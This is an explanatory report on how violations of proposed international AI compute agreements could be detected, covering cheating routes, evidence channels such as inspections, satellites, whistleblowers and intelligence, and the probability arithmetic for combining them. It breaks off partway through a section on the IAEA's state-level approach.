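# Combining sources of evidence to detect and deter violations of AI agreements

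## What must be detected, and what evidence is there?

AI agreements are commitments between states, or between companies, to limit how they develop or use advanced AI. Supporters hope that such limits would keep anyone from building systems that escape human control, help terrorists make weapons or give one country a decisive military advantage. Each party gains if the others hold back, but might gain more by secretly cheating while the others comply. So a government has little reason to sign unless it expects to find out when another party cheats. Arms control specialists use "verification" to mean checking whether parties comply, and "verifier" to mean the state or international body that does the checking.

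No agreement of this kind is in force, and the rules and methods for checking compliance are mostly still proposals. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping US-China deal to slow AI unlikely, but thought narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks might be possible.

### Why the limits fall on computing power

Most proposals limit compute, the computing power used for AI. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through specialized chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model slightly at each step. Running the finished model for users, known as inference, takes the same kinds of chips. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies compute as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers of the most capable systems cannot do without it.

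Compute is also hard to hide, at least in bulk. Somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool the chips, whereas algorithms and finished models are files that anyone can copy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized and frontier development takes thousands of them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design the chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can make them.

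In these proposals, analysts often measure stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e) and the size of training runs in FLOP. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes.

### Two proposed agreements

The more recent proposal is a scenario, *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the full text, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones (all but about 1.5% of them,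 by the project's estimate) and move them into data centers that the other side may audit. Training later resumes under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms but not their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Each side also builds new data centers in third countries within its rival's reach, so that neither can keep the machines if the deal collapses. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objected that the plan has no procedure for deciding which uses of compute to prohibit. In the scenario, the two presidents settle one such question by bargaining and threatening. This is a problem for verifiers as well as diplomats, because no one can estimate the chance of catching an undefined violation. A member of the project's team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose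 arrangement would improve on the present.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, published a draft treaty with much more precise limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring; smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much compute. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) together outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training perform about 8 × 10^15 operations a second, so they would reach the lower threshold in about two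 weeks and the upper one only after about four years. The draft also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify.

### Four ways to cheat

A party to either agreement could misuse a declared data center, for instance by reporting that its chips are serving customers when they are training a forbidden model. It could also build an undeclared data center. It could divert chips on their way from the factory to the monitored site, or secretly remove them from the site. Or its researchers could pursue banned work that needs few chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on unauthorized development and unauthorized data centers, as does most of the literature.

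Diversion is the only item on this list with a real track record. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The restriction is unilateral, but evading it takes much the same skills as evading an agreement would. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings to trace three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips likely still reach Chinese users. The study covers purchases by universities, shipment through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer. Chips got past the controls for years, but an outside organization could reconstruct part of the diversion from documents.

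Banned research is a difficult case for verification. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI would need only modest hardware. Restrictions on giant data centers would then no longer protect anyone. Another reader estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale compute, and thought a small laboratory was unlikely to make such a breakthrough. Neither reader gave measurements to support their view. If the first is right, a verifier has to monitor people as well as machines, and it can learn little about people by counting chips.

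Governments also have difficulty proving that they are hiding nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the field's main challenges. A government can show inspectors the data center it has, but the best evidence it can offer that it has no others is a series of searches that found nothing.

### The channels of evidence

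A channel is one source of evidence about compliance. Declarations come first, since most other channels serve to check them. In a declaration, a state or company lists its chips, its sites and perhaps what each machine was doing. The verifier does not learn what the declarer leaves out or mislabels. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing time by type of work. They argue that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6% even when companies try to manipulate the figures.

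Inspectors can count a data center's chips and install security cameras, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes, to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. But counting chips does not show what they compute, and inspectors learn nothing about buildings they are never sent to. Some treaties therefore allow a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at another party's request. Inspections also put the host's secrets at risk, since inspectors who can see more can take more information home.

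Remote sensing means observing from a distance, mainly by satellite. Analysts can spot large construction sites, cooling equipment and power lines without anyone's permission. They cannot tell from a photograph whether the machines inside are training a model or serving customers, and they may not recognize a small facility inside an ordinary factory.

Intelligence agencies recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computer networks. They can learn about plans, budgets and orders that satellite images don't show. But whether they can penetrate a particular secret program depends on skill and luck, and they often cannot show their evidence to others without exposing its source. Remote sensing and signals collection make up much of what treaty lawyers call national technical means, the tools a state can use without the other party's help. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended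 that US intelligence agencies develop unilateral ways to monitor AI compute.

Whistleblowers are insiders who report a violation, and they may know what outsiders cannot observe, such as what a research team is really working on. A verifier can also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. The success of both methods depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

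Two more channels are specific to AI hardware. Supply-chain records, such as sales ledgers and customs data, let investigators follow chips from factory to buyer, though they can lose track of the chips after a resale. Monitoring devices in or beside the chips could show what a data center is computing, which photographs and ledgers cannot show. However, these devices work only on chips that the verifier has already found.

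### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to combine these pieces, and draws on published work and 18 expert interviews. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, so research on a handful of chips falls outside its framework.

The verifier's task can be divided into four subgoals. Two concern declared uses of compute. The verifier has to confirm that the declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that those models, data and code have the required properties, such as a passing result on a safety test. The other two concern undeclared uses. The verifier has to account for all the computing done in known data centers, and establish that no one is hiding a data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Each subgoal covers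 violations that the others would miss. For example, a company could document one training run perfectly and carry out another on the same machines at night.

To meet these subgoals Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of them technical:

- Security features built into AI chips could log traces of the chips' activity for confidential analysis. This would give the closest view of what the chips do, but the verifier must then trust the chip's manufacturer, and states might have to replace insecure chips.
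- Network taps, devices that both sides have vetted, could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Analog sensors, such as power meters, could measure how hard a data center is working overall. A separate trusted cluster would rerun samples of the declared work to check that it is genuine. If the genuine work explains only two thirds of the electricity, someone has to explain the rest.

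The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews of personnel and national intelligence activities. According to the paper, each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, and the six are "largely independent", so one can cover for another's weak points. Their independence matters a good deal when calculating the overall chance of detection, but it is open to doubt because a determined government could work against several layers at once.

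Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information among the less robust mechanisms that could supplement the layers. This is reasonable because satellites can help search for hidden data centers but contribute very little to the other three subgoals.

However, it fits poorly with what is available now. The personnel layers need relatively little preparation, and physical inspections could begin as soon as governments grant access. Some security features are already common in AI chips, but Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that cheaters could get around all three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, found that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need further research and testing. Alexander estimated that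 the monitoring technology for Plan A was one to two years away. David (in Somerville) (2026) observes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that, in the meantime, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. An early agreement would therefore rely on a channel that the framework treats as a supplement, and on personnel layers whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues call unclear.

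### Misses and false alarms

No channel gives certainty, so analysts describe each one with probabilities. A conditional probability is how likely one thing is given that another is true. The probability of an alarm given that a site is cheating can be very different from the probability that a site is cheating given an alarm.

Suppose that inspectors measure power use at 1,000 data centers for a year, and that 20 of these are secretly training forbidden models. (The numbers are invented.) The measurements set off an alarm at 16 of the 20 violators. They also set one off at 49 of the 980 honest sites, because of faulty meters or unusual but innocent work. The detection probability, which is the chance of finding a violation of a given size within a stated time, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%.

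Only 16 of the inspectors' 65 alarms are real, even though the test sounds fairly good, so the probability that a flagged site is cheating is about 25%. If the inspectors accused every flagged site, they would be wrong about three times out of four. They could flag fewer honest sites by raising the alarm threshold, the strength of evidence at which they act, but they would probably miss more cheaters than the four they miss now.

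For a single instrument, engineers can find such percentages by staging violations and counting how many it detects. Nobody can do this for an AI agreement as a whole. No such agreement is in force, so there is no record of violators caught and missed, and even a long record would undercount those who escaped detection. The figures in this field therefore come from models of how a violator might behave, analogies with nuclear and other arms control, and the judgment of the estimators, who do not always agree. The Plan A team modeled covert projects, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties, in some detail, but one member wrote in *Additional research for Plan A* that many on the team had held different intuitions about them and that "substantial uncertainty" remained.

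## How is the detection probability of a single source estimated?

The detection probability is easiest to estimate for inspections, because the verifier chooses which sites to visit and can calculate the probability beforehand. For whistleblowers, intelligence and satellites, analysts have to infer it from past cases or assume a value.

### Inspections

Suppose that a country declares N data centers, that d of them are violating the agreement, and that inspectors pick n at random to visit. The chance that the first site is honest is (N − d)/N. If it is, N − 1 sites remain, of which N − d − 1 are honest, so the chance that the next one is honest too is (N − d − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying n fractions of this kind gives the chance that the inspectors see only honest sites. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that their sample includes at least one violator:

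P(sample includes a violator) = 1 − [(N − d)/N] × [(N − d − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)]

With 100 sites, three violators and ten visits, this comes to 27%. But inspectors can visit a violating site and miss the violation. If they recognize 80% of the violations at the sites they visit, the detection probability is about 27% × 80%, or 22%.

That last multiplication is a shortcut that gives the inspectors only one chance to recognize a violation, even when their sample contains two or three violators. The error is small for small samples but substantial for large ones. If the inspectors visited all 100 sites, the shortcut would give a detection probability of 80%, but they would miss all three violators only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 of the time, so the true figure is about 99%. A better estimate treats each violating site separately. If inspectors visit a fraction f of the sites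 and recognize a fraction r of the violations at the sites they visit, a given violating site escapes detection with probability 1 − rf. All d violating sites escape with a probability of roughly (1 − rf)^d, so the detection probability is about 1 − (1 − rf)^d.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) applies this formula to a 1967 treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no verification clause. Inspector satellites would approach the 7,852 working satellites of Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, fire a beam of high-energy photons at them and look for the neutrons that a warhead would give off. Huber set the recognition rate at 90% and the false alarm rate at 0.1%, then simulated how close the inspectors would have to come to achieve both. If they checked a random tenth of the satellites over five years, the probability of catching a state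 would be 9% if it hid one warhead, 37% if it hid five and 85% if it hid twenty.

In the formula, the detection probability depends on the recognition rate and the fraction of sites visited only through their product, so a verifier can gain as much from better instruments as from more visits. For example, visiting 10% of sites and recognizing 80% of violations gives the same detection probability as visiting 16% and recognizing 50%. Because d is an exponent, sampling works best against violations spread over many items.

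This is encouraging for checks inside a data center, where the items can be pieces of declared work instead of buildings. Suppose a company divides a year of declared computing into 10,000 segments and falsifies 300 of them to conceal a forbidden training run. A verifier who reruns 100 random segments, and can always recognize a false one, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If the company needed to falsify only three segments, the chance would be 3%.

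Verifiers can also start with a target detection probability and work out how many inspections they need to reach it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, does this for nuclear material. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), the agency's standards aim for a detection probability of about 90% when a state diverts a significant amount. The organization that monitors nuclear tests aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion. In the example of 100 data centers with three violators, inspectors would have to visit 67 sites to reach 90%. If only one site were cheating, they could not reach 90%, because even visiting every site would give them only an 80% chance. The parties therefore also need to agree on how large a violation they want to catch and, as Huber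 points out, on a deadline for catching it. In the example with three violators, visiting ten sites a year, with a new random selection each year, would raise the detection probability from 22% after one year to 53% after three. This assumes that the violation continues and that inspectors who miss it once are no more likely to miss it again.

The IAEA's 90% is a target, not a measured detection rate. It also concerns diversion of material, which the agency can detect by comparing a state's accounts with what inspectors find. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret program before 1991, partly because it used undeclared sites. A random sample of declared sites cannot include an undeclared data center, so the formula gives a zero probability of detecting one, however many declared sites inspectors visit.

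The recognition rate is the other weak point. Physicists can simulate how the material in a warhead responds to a beam. But a forbidden training run may use the same chips, cables and electricity as a legal one, so only trials with staged violations could show how often inspectors would notice the difference. Baker and colleagues list adversarial testing among the work still to be done. Until such tests are run, any figure for r, including the 80% used here, is a guess.

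### Whistleblowers

A verifier cannot draw a random sample of people with guilty secrets. The best-known attempt to put a number on leaks comes from an unexpected quarter. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked Moon landing, or a suppressed cure for cancer, would involve too many people to stay secret for long. The model supposes that a single leak from any insider, deliberate or accidental, is enough to expose the whole scheme. Each of N insiders has the same small chance p of leaking in a given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that the secret has come out after t years is then

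L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here e is about 2.718, and φ is the chance that at least one insider leaks in a year. When p is tiny, φ is close to N × p, so doubling the number of insiders has about the same effect as doubling the time.

To estimate p, Grimes used three American scandals that insiders had exposed and assumed that the chance of a leak had reached at least 50% by the time each was exposed.

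| Secret | People involved (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Leak rate per insider per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The highest rate is 60 times the lowest, a large enough difference to determine whether whistleblowers can be relied on. For a covert AI project with 1,000 insiders lasting three years, the lowest rate gives a 1.2% chance of a leak and the highest gives 48%. Grimes used the lowest rate and calculated that a group could have at most 2,531 members to keep its risk of exposure under 5% for five years. At the FBI rate, the limit would be about 42.

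The main objection is that Grimes fitted the model only to secrets that came out. Secrets that never leaked are missing from the sample, and nobody knows how many there are. Grimes concedes that this may push the estimated leak rate up, but argues that other choices push it down by more. For PRISM, for instance, Grimes counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000 as knowing the secret. If only 1,000 people knew, the estimated leak rate would be 30 times higher. This is a fair point about PRISM, but no one can measure how much the missing secrets raise the estimate, so the lowest rate may not be the cautious lower bound it appears to be.

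Critics also point out that a conspiracy can achieve its purpose before anyone exposes it. The Tuskegee study came to light after 25 years of unethical treatment, too late to help the men who had gone without penicillin. For an AI agreement, t has to be the time until the project succeeds, because a leak after that hardly counts as detection.

The original paper also had a mathematical error that let the chance that a secret had come out fall as the insiders died, even though an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed this by adding up the yearly risk over time. The calculations above assume a constant number of insiders, so the correction does not affect them.

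It is hard to say how well the leak rates would carry over to a secret AI project. All three cases involved American public institutions, and the people who exposed them could reach a free press. An engineer in an authoritarian state would risk more and might have nobody safe to tell. But none of the three leakers had the help that an agreement could offer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests secure, anonymous channels and asylum that extends to the whistleblower's family. Such measures should raise p, but there is no data on how much. A government could also lower p, for example by choosing loyal staff and telling most of them very little. The model leaves out discovery by outsiders, so its estimates cover only the whistleblower channel.

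### Intelligence

We can estimate how well intelligence agencies find secret programs by listing every covert nuclear program, with the dates it began and was discovered by outsiders, and calculating what share the agencies had found after one year, two years and so on. But if the list omits programs that nobody found, the estimate will be too high, even if the records of the other programs are perfect.

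Allison and Herzog count four clear cases that the international community has uncovered since 1991: Iraq's enrichment program, Iran's undeclared enrichment and heavy-water facilities, Syria's reactor at al-Kibar and North Korea's restarted program. Two of these began before 1991. The other two, over 34 years, give a rate of about 0.06 new programs a year. This rate includes only the programs that were discovered. If agencies found only half of all new programs, states would have started twice as many. The count is therefore not enough to estimate the detection probability, because calculating the number of attempts from the number of discoveries requires knowing that probability already.

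The two researchers therefore built a model, which they describe as a way to structure analysis and not as a forecast. Its subject is a race between technology for hiding nuclear weapons programs and technology for finding them. AI may help the hiders by replacing scarce experts and by guiding the design of smaller, less conspicuous facilities. It may help the seekers by searching satellite images and trade records for anomalies. The model gives each side a score. The hiders' score, P, starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, because commercial AI improves more or less continuously. The seekers' score, D, starts at 50 and rises in jumps, because governments tend to improve their detection methods after a crisis. A logistic equation turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a program is detected:

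Detection probability = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

When the seekers are far ahead, the result is close to 100%. When the hiders are far ahead it sinks to 10%, a floor that stands for the luck and mistakes that can always give a program away. (The paper first prints the equation without this floor and with the sign reversed, which would make hiders easier to catch as they improved. The version here fits the rest of the paper.)

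Allison and Herzog also assume that states start secret weapons programs at a rate of 0.05 a year, or half a program per decade. They report how many of these would go undetected over ten years. Dividing that number by one half gives the share of programs that escape, and hence the average detection probability:

| How fast hiding technology improves | Undetected programs in ten years | Average detection probability | The same with a crash program to improve detection |
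|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 years | 0.17 | 66% | 99% |
| Doubles about every 2 years | 0.26 | 48% | 74% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 0.40 | 19% | 22% |

The crash detection program consists of three large improvements in detection within six years, instead of two modest ones within seven. It nearly eliminates undetected programs when hiding technology improves slowly, but makes almost no difference when hiding technology improves very fast. In another version of the model, up to four times as many states try to hide a program when hiding technology is far ahead of detection. With the fastest growth in hiding technology and no crash program, this raises the chance of at least one undetected program within ten years from 33% to 76%.

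These results depend heavily on numbers that the researchers chose because they seemed plausible. The scores have no units, so nobody can measure whether the seekers are really 30 points ahead today. The equation is also very sensitive to the gap. The detection probability falls from 89% when the seekers lead by five points to 21% when they trail by five. Allison and Herzog say they set the steepness of the curve to match the IAEA's goal of about 90%, but with a 30-point lead the equation gives a detection probability above 99.99%. It gives 90% only when the lead is about five points. In the slowest of the three scenarios, detection is almost certain for the first several years, then falls to about 10% by the end of the decade. The 66% in the table averages these high and low periods.

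A detection probability measured this year may not hold for long if concealment improves continuously and detection improves only occasionally. Allison and Herzog find that when hiding technology is advancing quickly, making an improvement in detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the improvement. An AI agreement would face the same problem as methods improve for training models on small, scattered groups of chips. But a covert AI project leaves different traces from a uranium enrichment plant, so none of the percentages in the table should be applied to it.

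### Remote sensing

For satellites, the estimate can start from a count of the data centers already found. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a public database of AI data centers and measures its coverage by comparing the computing power at those sites with an estimate of all AI chips sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts coverage at 46% of the world's AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The database grew from 13 of the largest American data centers at its launch in November 2025 to 86 sites by September 2026.

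Epoch usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media, and only then looks at it from above, so we can't conclude that satellites have about a 46% chance of spotting a data center. In Madison County, Mississippi, for example, its researchers soon recognized a group of Amazon buildings, but they had already read that Amazon had data centers in the county. A government building a secret data center would not announce it. The researchers sometimes find a site by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in Ohio, they noticed others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Such finds are better evidence of what a search without tips could achieve, although here the researchers were already looking in a business park full of data centers.

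The 46% figure could also underestimate the chance of finding a hidden site. Epoch mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, prioritizes large ones and has concentrated on the United States, so some of the missing 54% are sites it hasn't tried to find. An intelligence agency could take sharper and more frequent images and combine them with intercepted messages. The coverage figure might therefore be too high or too low, and a blind trial would give a better estimate. Analysts could search a region without access to news or permits, and a referee could then count how many of the region's known data centers they had found.

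How well satellite images can identify a data center depends on its size and design. Analysts look for a combination of three features: rows of cooling units with large fans, backup generators, and an electrical substation. They estimate the computers' power use from the number and size of the fans, then use that to estimate the number of chips. Epoch estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method works less well on buildings whose cooling equipment is not visible from outside, such as Amazon's standard design, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but a state that wanted to hide a data center might accept the extra cost.

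The database also misses many sites that use less than 100 megawatts. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 100 megawatts is enough for about 50,000 H100s, some 3,000 times the 16 H100e that the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow outside monitored facilities. Satellites may thus be quite good at finding the largest training sites but of little help in checking whether anyone is breaking that limit. They are no use for finding the smallest clusters, which can still support important research. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than 8 H100e to develop, according to an analysis that Scher cites. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all. Researchers become easier to notice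 when they confirm that an idea still works at large scale, which usually takes much more computing power.

### How far to trust each estimate

The sampling formula has the best support because it follows from arithmetic, and inspectors can make its central assumption true by choosing sites at random. It lacks a recognition rate, which trials could supply. Epoch's coverage figure ranks second. It comes from observations of real data centers and has a stated margin of error, but it describes sites that hardly anyone was trying to hide. Grimes's leak rates are much weaker because they come from three cases, differ by a factor of 60 and contain a bias of unknown size. They do support the modest conclusion that a project with thousands of insiders is harder to keep secret than one with dozens. Allison and Herzog's percentages rank last because the researchers had to assume nearly every input.

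The best-supported estimate applies to declared data centers, which a careful cheater would avoid. For a secret site, the verifier has to rely mainly on satellites, informants and spies. No one knows enough to give a single detection probability for any of these sources, so a range is better, even one as wide as 1% to 48%.

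## How do several weak sources add up?

Weak channels can help a verifier in two ways. One of them may catch the violation outright, and the verifier can calculate the chance that at least one will. Several may also supply clues that are convincing only in combination, which the verifier can combine using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence.

### The chance that at least one channel succeeds

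Suppose that a country runs a secret data center, and that four channels could each expose it within a year. Challenge inspections have a 20% chance of doing so, whistleblowers 15%, satellites 10% and intelligence agencies 25%. (The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has reliable ones for a secret site.)

Adding the four chances gives 70%. This is too high, because it counts twice the cases in which two channels both find the data center. It is easier to work out the chance that all four miss it. Inspectors miss it 80% of the time. If the channels are independent, whistleblowers also fail in 85% of those cases, which leaves 68%. Satellites miss it in 90% of the remaining cases, which leaves 61%, and intelligence agencies in 75% of those, which leaves 46%. So the chance that at least one channel finds the data center is 54%. For any number of channels with detection probabilities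 p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the formula is:

P(at least one detects) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If the project has the same 0.459 chance of staying hidden each year, its chance of staying hidden for all three years is 0.459³, or about 10%. Four channels that would each probably miss it in any given year therefore have, together, about a 90% chance of finding it within three. Wasil and colleagues compare such a combination to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers the holes in the others.

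The formula requires conditional independence, which here means that if the data center exists, informants are no more likely to miss it when satellites have missed it. A government can break this assumption by taking measures against several channels at once, and the true figure is then lower than 54%.

A channel adds less to a group than it would achieve alone, because the other channels would have detected some of the same violations anyway. In the example, the satellites have a 10% chance of detection on their own, but removing them would lower the combined yearly chance by only five points, from 54% to 49%. Doubling the intelligence agencies' chance to 50% would raise the combined chance from 54% to 69%, slightly more than adding two new channels at 15% each.

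The same result can be expressed as a monthly rate, which is useful when a violation has to be detected within a certain number of months. If findings occur at random, at a constant average rate, a channel with a yearly detection probability p has a monthly rate of −ln(1 − p)/12. The rates of different channels can be added together, unlike their probabilities.

| Channel | Detection probability in one year | Average findings per month |
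|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspections | 20% | 0.0186 |
| Whistleblowers | 15% | 0.0135 |
| Satellites | 10% | 0.0088 |
| Intelligence agencies | 25% | 0.0240 |
| All four | 54% | 0.0649 |

The chance of detection within t months is 1 − e^(−0.0649t), which has the same form as Grimes's formula for leaks. It gives 54% after 12 months and 90% after 36, as before. Under this formula, half of such projects would be detected within about 11 months.

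A constant rate is a simplification. Satellites, for example, are probably more likely to detect a site while trucks and cranes are there than after the builders have left. If the rates change, the verifier can add them up month by month. The chance of detection reaches 90% once the total is about 2.3, regardless of when the rates are highest.

### Adding up inconclusive clues

So far each channel has either found the data center or found nothing. Much real evidence falls in between. A satellite image of a building with a great deal of cooling equipment might show a data center or a frozen-food warehouse. Bayes' rule handles such evidence most simply when analysts use odds instead of probabilities. The odds of a violation are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't, so a probability of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The rule is then:

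odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is a violation divided by its probability if there is none. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and does not change the estimated probability of a violation.

Suppose that analysts begin with a 2% probability that a certain province contains a secret data center. This starting point is their prior. Over the next year they receive four clues and estimate how probable each would be with and without a secret data center. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

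| Clue | Probability with a secret data center | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation after this clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new building has far more cooling than its owner's business needs | 60% | 10% | 6 | 11% |
| A local importer cannot account for several thousand AI chips | 40% | 5% | 8 | 49% |
| An informant reports that engineers from a state AI laboratory have moved to the province | 30% | 6% | 5 | 83% |
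| The local grid delivers power that no declared customer explains | 48% | 12% | 4 | 95% |

Each clue could have an innocent explanation, and even the strongest, the missing chips, would by itself raise the probability only from 2% to 14%. But the four ratios multiply to 960, which turns odds of 1 to 49 into about 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. The fourth clue raises the probability above 90%, which Baker and colleagues mention as a level of confidence that a verifier might consider sufficient.

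This multiplication is also valid only if the clues are conditionally independent. If the informant was only repeating a rumor that began with the satellite images, the third clue should add almost no evidence.

The final probability also depends on the analysts' estimates. If they had overstated each likelihood ratio by a factor of two, it would be 55%, not 95%. The prior matters just as much. A government that trusted its rival and started with a prior of 0.1% would end at 49%, while a suspicious one that started at 20% would end above 99%. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether to accuse anyone even if they interpreted every clue the same way.

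Simulations or trials can supply the likelihood ratios for a physical instrument. The inspector satellites that Huber simulated use a likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the detected neutrons would be with and without a warhead on board. They need this test because an ordinary satellite also gives off some neutrons when the beam hits it. No similar simulation exists for an informant's report, so analysts have to judge its ratio from the informant's record and access.

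### When a channel finds nothing

A clean result is evidence too, provided that the channel had a real chance of finding a violation. Its likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at a cheating site divided by the chance of one at an honest site:

likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − detection probability) / (1 − false alarm rate)

In the earlier example of 1,000 data centers, measurements of power use caught 80% of violators and falsely flagged 5% of compliant sites. The ratio for a site that sets off no alarm is therefore 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, which lowers the probability of cheating from 2% to 0.4%. Counting gives the same answer, since four of the 935 sites without an alarm are cheating. If the measurements had caught only 10% of violators, a clean result would have lowered the probability only to 1.9%.

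Suppose the verifier now demands a challenge inspection of the suspicious province and the inspectors find nothing wrong. If they have the same 80% chance of finding a real violation and the same 5% false alarm rate, the probability of a violation falls from 95% to 80%, and the analysts should remain worried. If the search were thorough enough to find a real violation 99% of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability to 17%.

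If false alarms are rare, the likelihood ratio for a year in which every channel finds nothing is the chance that they would all miss a violation. For the four channels above, this is 0.46. A government that put the probability of a secret data center at 20% could lower it to 10% after one such year and about 2% after three, as long as it had no reason to think a new project had begun in the meantime.

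Inspections of declared sites cannot reveal secret ones, so clean reports from them should not change anyone's opinion about whether secret sites exist. For a similar reason, the IAEA does not report that undeclared facilities are absent in a country with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its peaceful nuclear material. Most countries have such an agreement, and many also have an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to a much wider range of places at 24 hours' notice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that without the protocol the agency has very limited means of confirming or dismissing a suspicion.

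### Choosing the right calculation

Before anyone has cheated, negotiators can use the formula for at least one detection to decide whether an agreement has enough channels, and a government tempted to cheat can use it to estimate its risk of being caught. Once there is evidence about a particular party, Bayes' rule is useful for deciding what to do. As with alarms at a single site, a 90% chance of finding a violator within three years does not mean that a party under suspicion is 90% likely to be guilty.

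A verifier that waits for a single decisive alarm can also ignore useful evidence. Suppose each channel in the province example had reported a clue only if it was strong enough on its own to raise the probability to 50%. None would have reported anything, although their combined evidence was enough to raise the probability to 95%. Pooling weak clues can therefore reveal violations that the first formula counts as missed. But someone has to see all the clues, and intelligence agencies may be unwilling to share theirs with an international body.

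Since the probability of a violation rises in stages, the verifier can escalate its response in stages too. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with ambiguous evidence could first request clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and later demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspected machines or partial penalties. A request for clarification causes so little disruption that it is worth making at a probability of 11%, but shutting down a data center should require a much higher one.

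### How the IAEA evaluates a whole country

The IAEA has decades of experience in combining evidence about secret programs. It used to concentrate on individual nuclear facilities, but since the early 1990s it has increasingly considered each country's nuclear activities as a whole. It has called this practice the state-level concept since 2004. It writes a plan for each country, called a state-level approach, which sets out what inspectors and analysts should try to detect and how. It had such plans for 132 countries by the end of 2019, according to *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper by Bytchkov and Cooley from a Russian-American expert dialogue.

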